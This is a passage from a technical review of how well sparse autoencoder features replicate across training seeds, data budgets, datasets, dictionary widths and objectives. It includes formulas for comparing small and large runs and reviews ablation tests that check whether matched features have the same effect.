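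| Identifiability | All the best SAEs have the same features up to order, and clearly different features mean a clearly higher loss | No |

The proof shows how these fit together. Let $a$ be the largest gap, over all possible SAEs, between the loss on the sample and the loss $R$ over the whole distribution. Let $\eta$ be the amount by which training misses the lowest possible loss on the sample. If $R^\star$ is the lowest possible value of $R$, the trained SAE $\hat\theta$ satisfies

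$$R(\hat\theta) - R^\star \le 2a + \eta$$

The 2 is there because the loss measured on the sample can be up to $a$ too low for the trained SAE and up to $a$ too high for the best SAE. By identifiability, an SAE whose features are at least $\epsilon$ away from the best ones has an excess loss of at least $\Delta(\epsilon) > 0$. Once $2a + \eta$ falls below $\Delta(\epsilon)$ in both runs, each run's features are within $\epsilon$ of the same best features, so the two runs are within $2\epsilon$ of each other.

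More data makes $a$ smaller but does not guarantee a smaller $\eta$, because training can stop at a local optimum however large the sample is. If two different dictionaries tie for the lowest loss, $\Delta(\epsilon)$ is zero for some $\epsilon$ and the argument fails.

We cannot use the theorem to determine whether 5 million or 5 billion tokens are enough, because that would require values for $a$, $\eta$ and $\Delta(\epsilon)$, which nobody has measured for a real SAE. Since $q$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, the "small" run's data also grows without limit.

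The seed does not appear in the theorem, so if the assumptions held closely enough at realistic budgets, two runs with different initial weights would also find the same features. But only 42% of features matched in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment. Both runs trained on the same 8 billion tokens, so different samples can't explain the mismatch. Either training stopped short of the best solution or the objective did not single out one dictionary clearly enough.

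### Training longer on the same data

Several results presented at ICML 2026 workshops help separate the effect of training steps from that of training tokens. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss settled by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass over the data), when decoders from different seeds were still no more similar than random dictionaries. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 epochs before levelling off at an MMCS of 0.73.

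More epochs add training steps but no new examples. If the task takes two numbers as input, as is usual for such models, there are only $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible inputs. Agreement between seeds can therefore improve a great deal without new data, at least in a model this simple. If the larger budgets in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment came with more steps, the extra steps rather than the extra data may have improved agreement there too.

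Liu found a similar delay in three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. On the largest, dictionary width had seemed to determine how well seeds agreed, with a threshold in the ratio of features to effective dimensions. With enough training the threshold disappeared, and dictionaries with ratios from 1.3 to 10 all reached an MMCS of 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value. Stopping the training of wide dictionaries too early could also explain some of the effect of width reported elsewhere.

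These ratios look large because the random baseline is low. In the model's 1,024 dimensions, it is only about 0.10 to 0.12 for dictionaries of several hundred to 10,000 features. An MMCS of 4.3 to 4.7 times that value is roughly 0.4 to 0.55, so the average feature's nearest neighbour in the other run is still about 60 degrees away. Longer training removed the effect of width but left a lot of disagreement between seeds.

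*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that longer training raises decoder agreement but that agreement in activations and functional tests lags behind. Two runs can therefore have similar decoder directions before their features fire on the same inputs. Its abstract is identical to that of *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. Liu's paper makes much the same argument and may be a third version of the work.

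The delay makes sense if many different dictionaries reconstruct the activations almost equally well. Training quickly finds one of them, and the loss hardly changes after that. If slightly better dictionaries exist and are more alike, further training will slowly make the runs agree more, but the loss will improve too little to notice on a training curve. So a flat reconstruction loss is a poor reason to stop training if the aim is to find features that recur across runs.

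### From 10 million to 10 billion tokens

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the longest sweep. They kept the TopK setup of their main GPT-2 experiment and varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, training a separate set of SAEs from different seeds at each budget. They estimated how often each feature recurred across runs with the same budget. This avoids the main problem with comparing small runs to a single large reference, because it also measures whether the large runs agree with one another.

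The unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8% of the dictionary, or about 1,300 features per run. The stable share kept rising up to 10 billion tokens, but at a slowing rate. So additional data mostly made moderately reliable features more reliable and did little for the features that almost never recur.

The plateau may begin well before 10 billion tokens. At one billion tokens, the unstable share was already about 10% in one of the group's tables and 8% in another. The further drop at 10 billion is no larger than that difference.

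A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain why the remaining features are unstable. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, or about 1.8 million times in one billion tokens. Some are much rarer, but a typical unstable feature had plenty of examples.

The sweep increased tokens and training steps together, so it cannot separate their effects. With batches of 8,192, runs took about 1,200 steps at the smallest budget and about 1.2 million at the largest. All the runs at a given budget trained on the same activations in the same order, so the early improvement cannot come from their samples becoming more alike. It could come from longer training, or from extra examples making the objective favour one dictionary more clearly. Training on 100 million tokens repeated 100 times would help to distinguish these explanations. If the unstable share fell as far as it did with 10 billion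 distinct tokens, the extra steps would be enough to explain the improvement.

Whatever caused the early improvement, the disagreement that remains at the plateau looks like the kind that, under the theorem, more data does not reduce. Near-ties between dictionaries would produce it, and so would local optima that further training cannot escape. The result comes from one type of SAE on one layer of a small model, so the level of the plateau may not hold elsewhere. On the same layer, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features.

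### Different text, different features

Changing the source of the training text can reduce agreement more than changing the seed. In informal tests on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, pairs of TopK SAEs with 12,288 features shared about 55% of their features when trained on the same text with different seeds, but only 6% to 29% when trained on different datasets with the same seed. Overlap was lowest between SAEs trained on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories, and those trained on RedPajama, a broad collection of web pages, books and code. It was still only 29% between SAEs trained on RedPajama and those trained on the Pile, another broad collection.

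A shared seed should make features easier to match, so the true effect of the dataset may be even larger. But each comparison used a single pair of runs, and the SAEs were probably still changing, since in the same tests an SAE at 100 million tokens shared only about 70% of its features with one at 400 million. The SAEs also reconstructed activations from one another's datasets fairly well, so good reconstruction is again weak evidence that two dictionaries contain the same features.

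Unlike the others, this kind of disagreement arises because two datasets give different distributions of activations, so the best dictionary for one may not be the best for the other. For example, a feature for legal citations is useful on court opinions but almost worthless on children's stories. Datasets may also contain different amounts of the same subject. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, common groups of concepts got more than a proportional share of features. If language models follow this pattern, a subject that is twice as common in one dataset would get about 2.5 times as many features there.

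How a researcher selects activations from a single dataset can have the same effect. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens on Gemma 2 2B, farthest-point sampling raised the average length of the training activations by 29%. The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less well than those trained on random samples but scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons across all models. The theorem does not cover farthest-point sampling, because this method changes the distribution. Ghosh and colleagues do not break down the matching results by sampling method, so we don't know how much the features themselves changed.

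The choice of text may also affect how well seeds agree. Cho and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found better agreement across seeds when they trained SAEs on text the model itself had generated. They argue that outside text can be partly unlike what a model has learned to process.

More tokens would not make SAEs trained on different sources agree, because each would learn the best dictionary for its own text. If the goal is to list everything a model represents, the SAE needs a training mixture broad enough to cover what the model can do. Losing a feature when the training data changes from legal text to children's stories is different from losing it when the seed changes, because both dictionaries may describe the model correctly on the text they cover.

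## How should a small run be compared with a large one?

Researchers often score a small run by counting how many of its features also appear in a large one, as Ghosh and colleagues did with their 500-million-token reference. This method attributes every mismatch to the small run, even though the large run also depends on its seed.

### Three agreements instead of one

We need several runs at each size to separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. We then score agreement among the small runs, between the small and large runs, and among the large runs. Three runs at each size give 3 small–small pairs, 9 small–large pairs and 3 large–large pairs.

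Every run needs its own initial weights and, ideally, its own sample of text. Text shared among the small runs could inflate the small–small score, and weights or text shared between a small run and a large one could inflate the small–large score.

Ghosh and colleagues measured only agreement between small and large runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues measured only agreement between runs of the same size, so neither study can show whether small and large runs tend to learn the same features.

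Repeating the large run takes most of the compute. Three runs at 50 million tokens and three at 500 million use 1.65 billion tokens in total, 91% of them in the large runs. Public collections of SAEs often can't replace these runs. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, wanted to compare seeds on Pythia 70M but found no public release with a second seed, and so trained eight pairs of SAEs from scratch.

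### A correction for seed noise

A simple model shows how to combine the three scores. It is only an illustration, and real dictionaries break some of its assumptions.

Suppose there is a fixed list of candidate features. A small run contains candidate $i$ with probability $p_i$, and a large run of equal width contains it with probability $q_i$. Two independent small runs then both contain it with probability $p_i^2$. Adding up over all candidates and dividing by the width $F$ gives the expected share of features in common for each kind of pair:

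$$SS = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i p_i^2, \qquad SL = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i p_i q_i, \qquad LL = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i q_i^2$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, small–large agreement cannot exceed the geometric mean of the other two:

$$R = \frac{SL}{\sqrt{SS \times LL}} \le 1$$

The ratio $R$ reaches 1 only if the probabilities $p_i$ are proportional to the $q_i$, meaning that each feature's probability relative to the others is the same at both sizes. Psychologists use a formula of the same form, called the correction for attenuation, to estimate how strongly two traits correlate when the tests for both are unreliable.

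Here are two invented cases with the same raw small–large score:

| | Small–small | Small–large | Large–large | Highest possible small–large | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy runs, similar features | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Repeatable runs, different features | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The runs in the upper row replicate too poorly across seeds to share much more than 29%, so the low figure mostly reflects seed noise. In the lower row, runs of the same size agree fairly well with each other but not with runs of the other size, so the extra data has changed which features the SAE learns.

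A small run can be worse than a large one even when the ratio is near 1. The upper row is close to what we would see if small runs found each recurring feature of the large runs two thirds as often and filled the rest of their dictionaries with features that never recur. Someone who wants to rely on a particular feature would still be much better off with the large run. A ratio near 1 only rules out that the small runs have converged on a different set of features.

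Even without a second large run, a few small runs can put a lower bound on $R$. Large–large agreement cannot exceed 1, so $R$ must be at least $SL/\sqrt{SS}$, which is 0.65 in the upper row. The model also implies that two large runs would agree on at least $SL^2/SS$ of their features, or 42%. If a second large run later shows much lower agreement, either the scores were noisy or the model is wrong.

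The ratio is sensitive to errors in the scores used to compute it. If the true small–small agreement in the upper row were 0.16 or 0.24 instead of 0.20, the ratio would be 1.08 or 0.88. A jackknife over runs, applied to the whole ratio, would give a reasonable error bar. Papers should also report the three raw scores, because very different scores can produce the same ratio.

### Where the model fails

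The model treats a feature as either present or absent, but SAEs also learn features imprecisely. Suppose every run finds some direction, with a cosine to its ideal version of 0.80 in small runs and 0.95 in large ones. If the errors are independent, they will be nearly orthogonal in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the cosines between runs will be roughly the products:

| Pair | Cosine | Match at 0.7? |
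|---|---|---|
| Small–small | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 | No |
| Small–large | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | Yes |
| Large–large | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 | Yes |

A small run would match the large runs on this feature but not the other small runs. If many features behaved this way, a ratio based on counts could be well above 1. The cosines still obey the formula, since 0.76 divided by the square root of 0.64 × 0.90 is 1, so the ratio is worth calculating from average cosines as well as from counts. Features without a real counterpart add about the same chance similarity to all three averages, which pushes the ratio towards 1, so the chance baseline has to be subtracted first.

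The fixed list of candidates is also unrealistic. A small run might have one feature for cities while a large run has separate features for Paris and Tokyo. The model counts these as unrelated candidates, so the ratio falls even though the features cover many of the same inputs.

A dictionary has limited space, so whether a run contains one candidate feature affects its chance of containing another. The expected overlaps are still correct, because they require independence between runs but not between features within a run. The dependence within a run only affects how much the scores vary.

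### What budget should a baseline get?

A similar problem arises when researchers compare a new method with an older one. An undertrained baseline will look more dependent on its seed than it needs to be, and the new method will get the credit. There are three common ways to set the budgets, and each helps a different kind of method:

| What the comparison holds equal | What it favours | Main weakness |
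|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Methods that do more work on each token | It ignores cost |
| Compute | Methods with cheap training steps | The result depends on the code and hardware |
| Convergence (each method trains until its score stops changing) | Slow methods that end up with good scores | Someone has to choose the score and the stopping rule |

It makes sense to compare runs at equal token counts when activations are scarce, and at equal compute when the budget is limited. For a claim that one objective gives more repeatable features than another, it is best to compare runs at convergence, because otherwise the difference might disappear with more training.

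Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve the network's output, which took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. To account for this, they retrained the ordinary SAEs with twice as much text, and separately with 76,800 features instead of 46,080. Neither change noticeably improved the trade-off between sparsity and the network's performance. This is a good check, but doubling the text matches only the low end of the difference in training time. It also doesn't show whether the extra text would have made the ordinary SAEs agree better across seeds.

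Bushnaq and colleagues compared methods trained on very different amounts of data. Their parameter decomposition trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 13 billion tokens. The transcoders trained on 500 million tokens, about 26 times fewer. Each step of the parameter decomposition also takes more compute, since it trains a separate transformer to predict which pieces of the weights matter and searches for damaging deletions. The parameter decomposition needed fewer active parts than transcoders with their usual objective to reach the same loss, but we don't know how much of that advantage would remain if the transcoders had trained for longer.

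Convergence-matched comparisons depend on which score is used to judge convergence. Reconstruction is the usual choice, but it can settle long before agreement between seeds does. SAEs with very different training budgets can also have similar reconstruction. Li's SAEs trained on about 200 million activations and left 10.9% of the variance unexplained at one layer and about 15.5% at the next. Public SAEs trained on 8.2 billion tokens, about 41 times as many, left 12.5% and 14.8%. The two sets are not directly comparable, because Li's SAEs have half the width and twice as many active features, but matching on reconstruction does not control for such differences. A researcher can reach the same reconstruction with more training or with more active features, and these may have opposite effects on agreement between seeds.

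### Old scores and new scores

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves compute but usually makes the comparison meaningless. In Gerasimov and colleagues' sweep, the share of stable features was still rising at 10 billion tokens. A new method trained on 10 billion tokens could therefore beat a published score from 500 million tokens without being any better. The two runs may also differ in the model's dimensions, the dictionary width, the text and the rule for dead features.

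Even a score that seems to have a natural scale can mislead. Bushnaq and colleagues report the "pretraining compute recovered" by their decomposition. They replace the network with the decomposed version, measure the loss, and find what share of its training compute the original network had used when it had the same loss. Their decomposition recovered 8% to 27%, depending on how they selected the active pieces. They compare this with 10% for an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

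The comparison has some merit, since the SAE replaced one layer of GPT-4 while the decomposition replaced 24 weight matrices across a whole model. But that model has only 67 million parameters, and the score depends on the shape of each model's training curve. When the loss falls slowly late in training, a tiny increase in loss can eliminate most of the compute recovered. Keeping every piece of the decomposition active raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72 but lowered the compute recovered to 82%. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models this way assumes they trained with similar efficiency.

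It is safer to retrain the old method on the same model and text at several budgets. Plotting agreement between seeds against budget then gives one curve per method. The vertical gap between the curves is the difference in agreement at a given budget, and the horizontal gap is how much extra data one method needs to match the other's agreement. If the curves cross, a comparison at a single budget could favour either method.

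The gap between two types of SAE can change with the size of the run even when their ranking doesn't. On Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs matched their reference on 13 times as many features as the BatchTopK SAEs at 5 million tokens, but only 1.6 times as many at 50 million. Either ratio alone would give a poor idea of how the two types compare.

Each point on such a curve should come from a run that was meant to end there. A checkpoint from the middle of a longer run is usually worse, because the learning rate has not yet come down. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, lower it only in the last fifth of training. Bushnaq and colleagues' method also changes the objective during training. The exponent in the penalty on active pieces falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.4 over the whole run, so a halfway checkpoint has trained only with exponents of 1.2 or more. Settings such as the learning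 rate may also need tuning at each budget, with equal effort for both methods.

### Equal on which measure?

Two runs with equal budgets can still differ in sparsity and accuracy, and it is rarely possible to match both. Braun and colleagues compared three types of SAE that raised GPT-2's loss by similar amounts (0.125 to 0.145). Ordinary SAEs used 69 active features per token, while those trained only on the network's output used about 28.

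The choice of which quantity to match can change the conclusion. Braun and colleagues compared automated interpretability scores for ordinary SAEs and for a type trained to preserve the model's output and its activations at later layers. When the SAEs had similar numbers of active features, they found no difference. When the SAEs had similar effects on the loss, the new type scored significantly better at two of the three layers. Both results are correct, but reporting only one would mislead readers.

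*Beyond SAEs* (2026) avoids depending on a single setting by comparing methods on a grid of three widths and three sparsity levels on Pythia 160M. These are its results for one width at about 32 active features per token:

| Method | Variance explained | DCS | MCC | Duplicate features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 247 |
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 15 |
| BatchTopK | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 13 |
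| Matryoshka | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 874 |

DCS and MCC both measure agreement between seeds. MP-SAE, which picks its active features one at a time, is as repeatable as TopK by DCS but the least repeatable of the five by MCC. Its many duplicate features probably explain the gap, because MCC matches features one-to-one, so each copy needs its own partner, while DCS allows several copies to match the same nearest neighbour.

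The ReLU SAEs in *Beyond SAEs* had about one dead feature each and the highest agreement of the five. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs on the same model had low agreement (0.47). The comparison fits the idea that dead features, rather than the L1 penalty, caused the low score.

### When the large run is also wider

A one-to-one comparison cannot be fair if one dictionary is larger, because most of the larger one's features must go unmatched. The ratio $R$ also fails. Suppose a dictionary of 4,000 features and one of 32,000 are both perfectly repeatable, and the larger one contains every feature of the smaller. The ratio, calculated from the numbers of shared features, is then $4{,}000/\sqrt{4{,}000 \times 32{,}000}$, or only 0.35.

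Leask and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compare widths by stitching, which means moving features from a wide SAE into a narrow one. Each feature keeps its own encoder and decoder directions. If $S$ is the set of features from the narrow SAE and $L$ the set from the wide one, the stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \alpha b_S + (1-\alpha)b_L + \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i + \sum_{j \in L} z_j d_j$$

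where $b_S$ and $b_L$ are the decoder biases of the two SAEs and $\alpha$ is the share of features that come from the narrow one.

Leask and colleagues took an SAE with 768 features on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and added features from a 1,536-feature SAE one at a time. Adding a feature usually reduced the reconstruction error if its cosine similarity to the nearest feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. They call these features novel because they carry information that the smaller SAE lacks. Adding a feature with a similarity above 0.7 usually increased the error, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice.

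Features in the larger dictionary that have counterparts in the smaller one must replace them, not join them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of features whose cosine similarity was above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a unit. They went from 768 features to 12,288, doubling the width at each stage, by adding the novel features and then making the swaps. Both additions and swaps improved reconstruction on average. Additions increased the number of features active on each input, and swaps usually reduced it.

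A wider SAE therefore covers things that a narrow one misses and divides up some of what the narrow one already covers. A single match rate would mix these two differences together, and neither means that the narrow SAE is wrong.

Some of the novel features could still come from the difference in seed. If we stitched features from a second 768-feature SAE into the first, some would probably reduce the error too, because the two runs had learned different features. The number of novel features at equal width would be a baseline for the number that appear when the width doubles.

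Wide SAEs can also combine features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two to represent a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger set even though it adds no information.

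The usual scores can be misleading in this example. If the six directions are orthogonal and "blue square" is an equal mix of "blue" and "square", its cosine with each is 0.71. Every feature in either dictionary then has a nearest neighbour above 0.7, so the match rate is 100% both ways, even though the dictionaries have no feature in common.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. For example, it split a direction for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

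The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so nearly half of the variance was not captured by combinations of a few shared parts. Given only descriptions of the parts it did find, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. These parts resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from that SAE and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

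They conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete set of basic features, and recommend trying several widths for each task. If so, agreement with a wider SAE is a poor test of whether a narrow one replicates. It is better to compare two seeds at each width, and to report separately the share of narrow features with at least one counterpart in the wide SAE and the share with several.

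### A method that leaves spare capacity unused

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting altogether. Suppose it split one mechanism into many specialised pieces and marked only one as important on each input. The model would then have to work equally well with any combination of the other pieces deleted, or with none deleted. During training, the method leaves random or deliberately harmful selections of these pieces switched on. Their outputs would add up to something too large and pointing the wrong way, so the loss would rise. A transcoder avoids this penalty because its inactive features contribute nothing.

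They tested the argument by training decompositions with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the capacity of their main one. All four used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. By contrast, transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 features both used nearly all of their capacity.

Some features of the smaller version had more than one match in the larger one, where a match is a cosine above 0.5 between output directions. The share of such features was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders going from 4,000 to 32,000 features, and 2.7% for the parameter decomposition going from the smallest size to the largest.

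The 2.7% is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because a piece with no match in the larger version can't be counted as split. In Bushnaq and colleagues' test across seeds, the output directions of two parameter decompositions had an average nearest-neighbour cosine of only 0.48, which is below the threshold for a match. Many pieces may therefore have had no match in the larger version. A method that returned completely different pieces on every run would score close to 0% on the splitting test and appear never to split pieces.

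A fair comparison would also need the share of matched pieces that have several matches, and the same count between two runs of equal size, to show how many multiple matches occur without any change in capacity. Without these figures, the constant number of pieces in use is the better evidence, because it doesn't depend on matching. It shows that extra capacity doesn't produce extra pieces, but it doesn't show that the pieces stay the same.

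### When the objectives differ

Methods often look best on the task they were trained on. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their parameter decomposition had a better trade-off between sparsity and loss than transcoders trained with the standard objective of reproducing each layer's output. For a fairer comparison, they retrained the transcoders to preserve the network's final output, as the parameter decomposition does, and the parameter decomposition no longer had an overall lead.

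How they replaced the layers mattered even more. The network has four MLP layers, and there are three ways to test a set of transcoders:

- **Clean input.** All four layers are transcoders, but each receives the activations of the original network.
- **Error-propagating.** All four layers are transcoders, and each receives whatever the earlier ones produced, including their errors.
- **Single layer.** One transcoder replaces one layer, and the rest of the network stays as it was.

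If the transcoders copied each layer perfectly, all three tests would give the same result. The actual increases in loss were far apart:

| Decomposition | Same test as in training | Different test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with errors propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
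| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Changing the test made the transcoders 3 to 20 times worse. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that transcoders trained while errors propagate learn to compensate for one another's errors, and so describe what each layer does poorly. The parameter decomposition gave similar results on all three tests, although the best transcoders did better than it on the test that matched their training.

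Part of the weight decomposition's stability probably comes from its training, which deletes random selections of pieces from random sets of weight matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that these deletions include patterns much like the clean-input and error-propagating tests, so none of the tests was really new to it. Training transcoders on a random mix of the three tests would show whether they could become as stable.

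The parameter decomposition also does worse under a harder test. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original network's. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. They doubt that a good decomposition should withstand every possible combination, but the result still depends heavily on how long the search runs. A comparison of a small run and a large one should therefore use the same tests and settings for both, including at least one test that neither was trained to pass.

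The three-agreement design can also compare features learned under two different objectives instead of at two sizes. Braun and colleagues made most of the necessary comparisons. SAEs trained only on the network's output had little in common with ordinary SAEs or, across seeds, with one another. Their mismatch with ordinary SAEs is therefore hard to attribute to the objective.

Comparing ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained to also preserve later activations is more informative, because each type learned similar features when trained with a second seed. The two types closely shared one group of features but differed sharply on another. Seed noise is unlikely to explain that difference, so the change of objective probably altered what the SAEs learned.

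## Do matched features do the same thing in the model?

A researcher who deletes or amplifies a feature needs its match in another run to affect the model in the same way. Similar decoder directions don't guarantee this, because two features with different encoders can add the same vector on different inputs. In an image model, one feature might fire on an animal's ears and the other on its paws.

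Removing an SAE feature can have no effect even when its direction almost perfectly matches that of a known feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matches each of 22 known features in a toy model to the closest SAE feature. In a well-trained SAE, removing the matched feature typically changed its target about 169 times as much as everything else. But two of the 22 matches never fired when the known feature appeared on its own, so removing them did nothing, although their cosines to the known features were above 0.9999. In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 never fired. Across both SAEs, the cosine had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the ratio between the change in the target and the change in everything else, so direction is informative but leaves much of the variation in effect unexplained.

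### Removing a feature and its match

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched features from different seeds have the same effect. The experiments used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. These models cut an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch, called a token, which they refine layer by layer.

Li removes a feature by subtracting its contribution from every token at one layer, then runs the later layers and records how the encoder's output changes. The next step is to do the same with the feature's match in another SAE, chosen by one-to-one matching on decoder directions. If $\delta$ is the change from removing the feature and $\delta'$ is the change from removing its match, the output error is

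$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

where the sums run over held-out images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as long as the first change. A match whose removal does nothing would score 1.

Whether a pair passes can depend on which feature we start from. If removing the match changes the output in the same direction but half as much as removing the original feature, the error is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes. If we start from the weaker feature, its match has twice the effect, so the error is 1 and the pair fails.

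Before the main experiment, Li checked the test on altered copies of each SAE. One kind of copy reordered and rescaled the features without changing what they add, and every pair passed. The other kept all the decoder directions but shuffled the encoders among the features. Each feature still had a partner with a decoder cosine of 1, but no pair passed.

### How many pairs pass?

The experiment had three settings, with five ReLU SAEs in each. The seeds changed the initial weights and the order of the tokens but not the 4,000 training images. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched them with features in the other four, for 2,560 pairs per setting.

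| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | 512 (20%) | 1,338 (52%) | 2,016 (79%) |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pass if the limit is 0.1 | 7.5% | 33.7% | 61.1% |
| Pass if the limit is 0.5 | 16.3% | 46.3% | 74.9% |

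The limit of 0.25 is a choice, but changing it doesn't alter the order of the settings. Nearly the same numbers of pairs also passed on 500 new images.

The third row of the table requires both cosines to be above 0.7. It differs from a strict match only in not requiring a separate encoder matching to pick the same pair. Every passing pair met this condition, but 41% of the pairs that met it failed in the first setting, 21% in the second and 11% in the third. A count at the usual threshold therefore overstates how many features have a counterpart that does the same thing.

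The reason the settings differ so much is less clear. At layer 6, the SAEs used 552 features to rebuild a vector of 768 numbers, so they were hardly sparse. In language models, SAEs with many active features also agree poorly across seeds, so the number of active features alone could explain the low share at layer 6. Width probably matters too. At layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed in the SAEs with 6,144 features, on which Li designed the test, compared with 70% at half that width.

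The SAEs also had little training data. The 4,000 images provide about one million DINOv2 tokens, and each SAE trained on the equivalent of 80 passes over them. More images might raise the share of passing pairs.

The same features tend to pass in every comparison. In the three settings, 50, 211 and 368 of the 640 sampled features passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If every feature in a setting had the same independent chance of passing each comparison, we would expect fewer than 1, about 19 and about 153. So the split between features that recur reliably and features that rarely do also appears when we compare effects. Li's error bars account only for the choice of features, not the choice of seeds.

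### What the controls rule out

Li used three controls to see how often unrelated features would pass:

| Control | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second SAE has random decoder directions | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 3,200 |
| Second SAE trained on random vectors (surrogate) | not run | 0 of 2,560 | 1 of 2,560 |
| Matches shuffled among trained features | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 |

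The random-decoder control is easy to beat. A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any learned feature, so removing it is unlikely to reproduce that feature's effect. The surrogate control is more demanding because its SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real tokens, so they could learn which directions vary most. Even so, only one pair passed. Unfortunately, Li did not run this control at layer 6, where an edit has the most layers left to pass through.

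Shuffling the matches tests whether any two trained features would pass. None of the shuffled pairs passed, while 54, 230 and 356 of the 512 correctly matched pairs for the same features did. Li set the limit of 0.25 and the other two controls in advance, but added this control and the results at other limits after seeing the main results.

Li was also unable to test, as planned, whether passing features keep the same meaning across seeds. Li tried to name each feature after the type of object it fires on, but more than nine in ten features did not fire mainly on any one type in the image annotations, so there were too few names to compare.

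### Could a group of features replace one?

A feature could fail the test because the second SAE has split it into several narrower ones. Li checked this by replacing the single match with a group of features from the second SAE. In one method, Li added features one at a time, up to eight, each time choosing the one that brought the group's combined contribution closest to the original feature's. In the other, Li used ridge regression to fit a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features.

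Neither the eight-feature method nor ridge regression helped much. With the eight-feature method, 304, 1,058 and 1,795 pairs passed in the three settings, almost the same as with the single match. With ridge regression, 345, 1,104 and 1,852 passed. Among the pairs with at least one cosine of 0.7 or less, only 2 of 2,048, 4 of 1,222 and 11 of 544 passed with ridge regression.

Splitting therefore explains few of the failures. Merging is still a possible explanation, because there may be no sum of broad features that isolates a narrow one. The two runs may also have divided the same subspace along different axes. In both cases, groups of features from the two runs could have similar effects even though no single feature has a counterpart.

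### A cheaper test at the edited layer

Running the later layers for every removal is slow. Li therefore also compared what the two features add at the layer where the edit takes place. This requires three quantities:

- $c$, the decoder cosine
- $\rho$, the cosine between the two features' activations, taken over all tokens
- $r$, the length of the match's list of activations divided by the length of the first feature's list

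Let the first feature have activation $z_t$ on token $t$ and decoder direction $d$, and let the match have $z'_t$ and $d'$. Both directions have length one, so the squared difference between their contributions on one token is

$$\|z'_t d' - z_t d\|^2 = z_t'^2 + z_t^2 - 2c\,z_t z'_t$$

We then add this up over all tokens and divide by $\sum_t z_t^2$. By the definition of $r$, the first term becomes $r^2$. The second becomes 1. The sum of $z_t z'_t$ is $\rho$ times the lengths of the two lists, so dividing it by the squared length of the first list gives $r\rho$. The layer error is therefore

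$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here are some values, again with a limit of 0.25:

| $c$ | $\rho$ | $r$ | Layer error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
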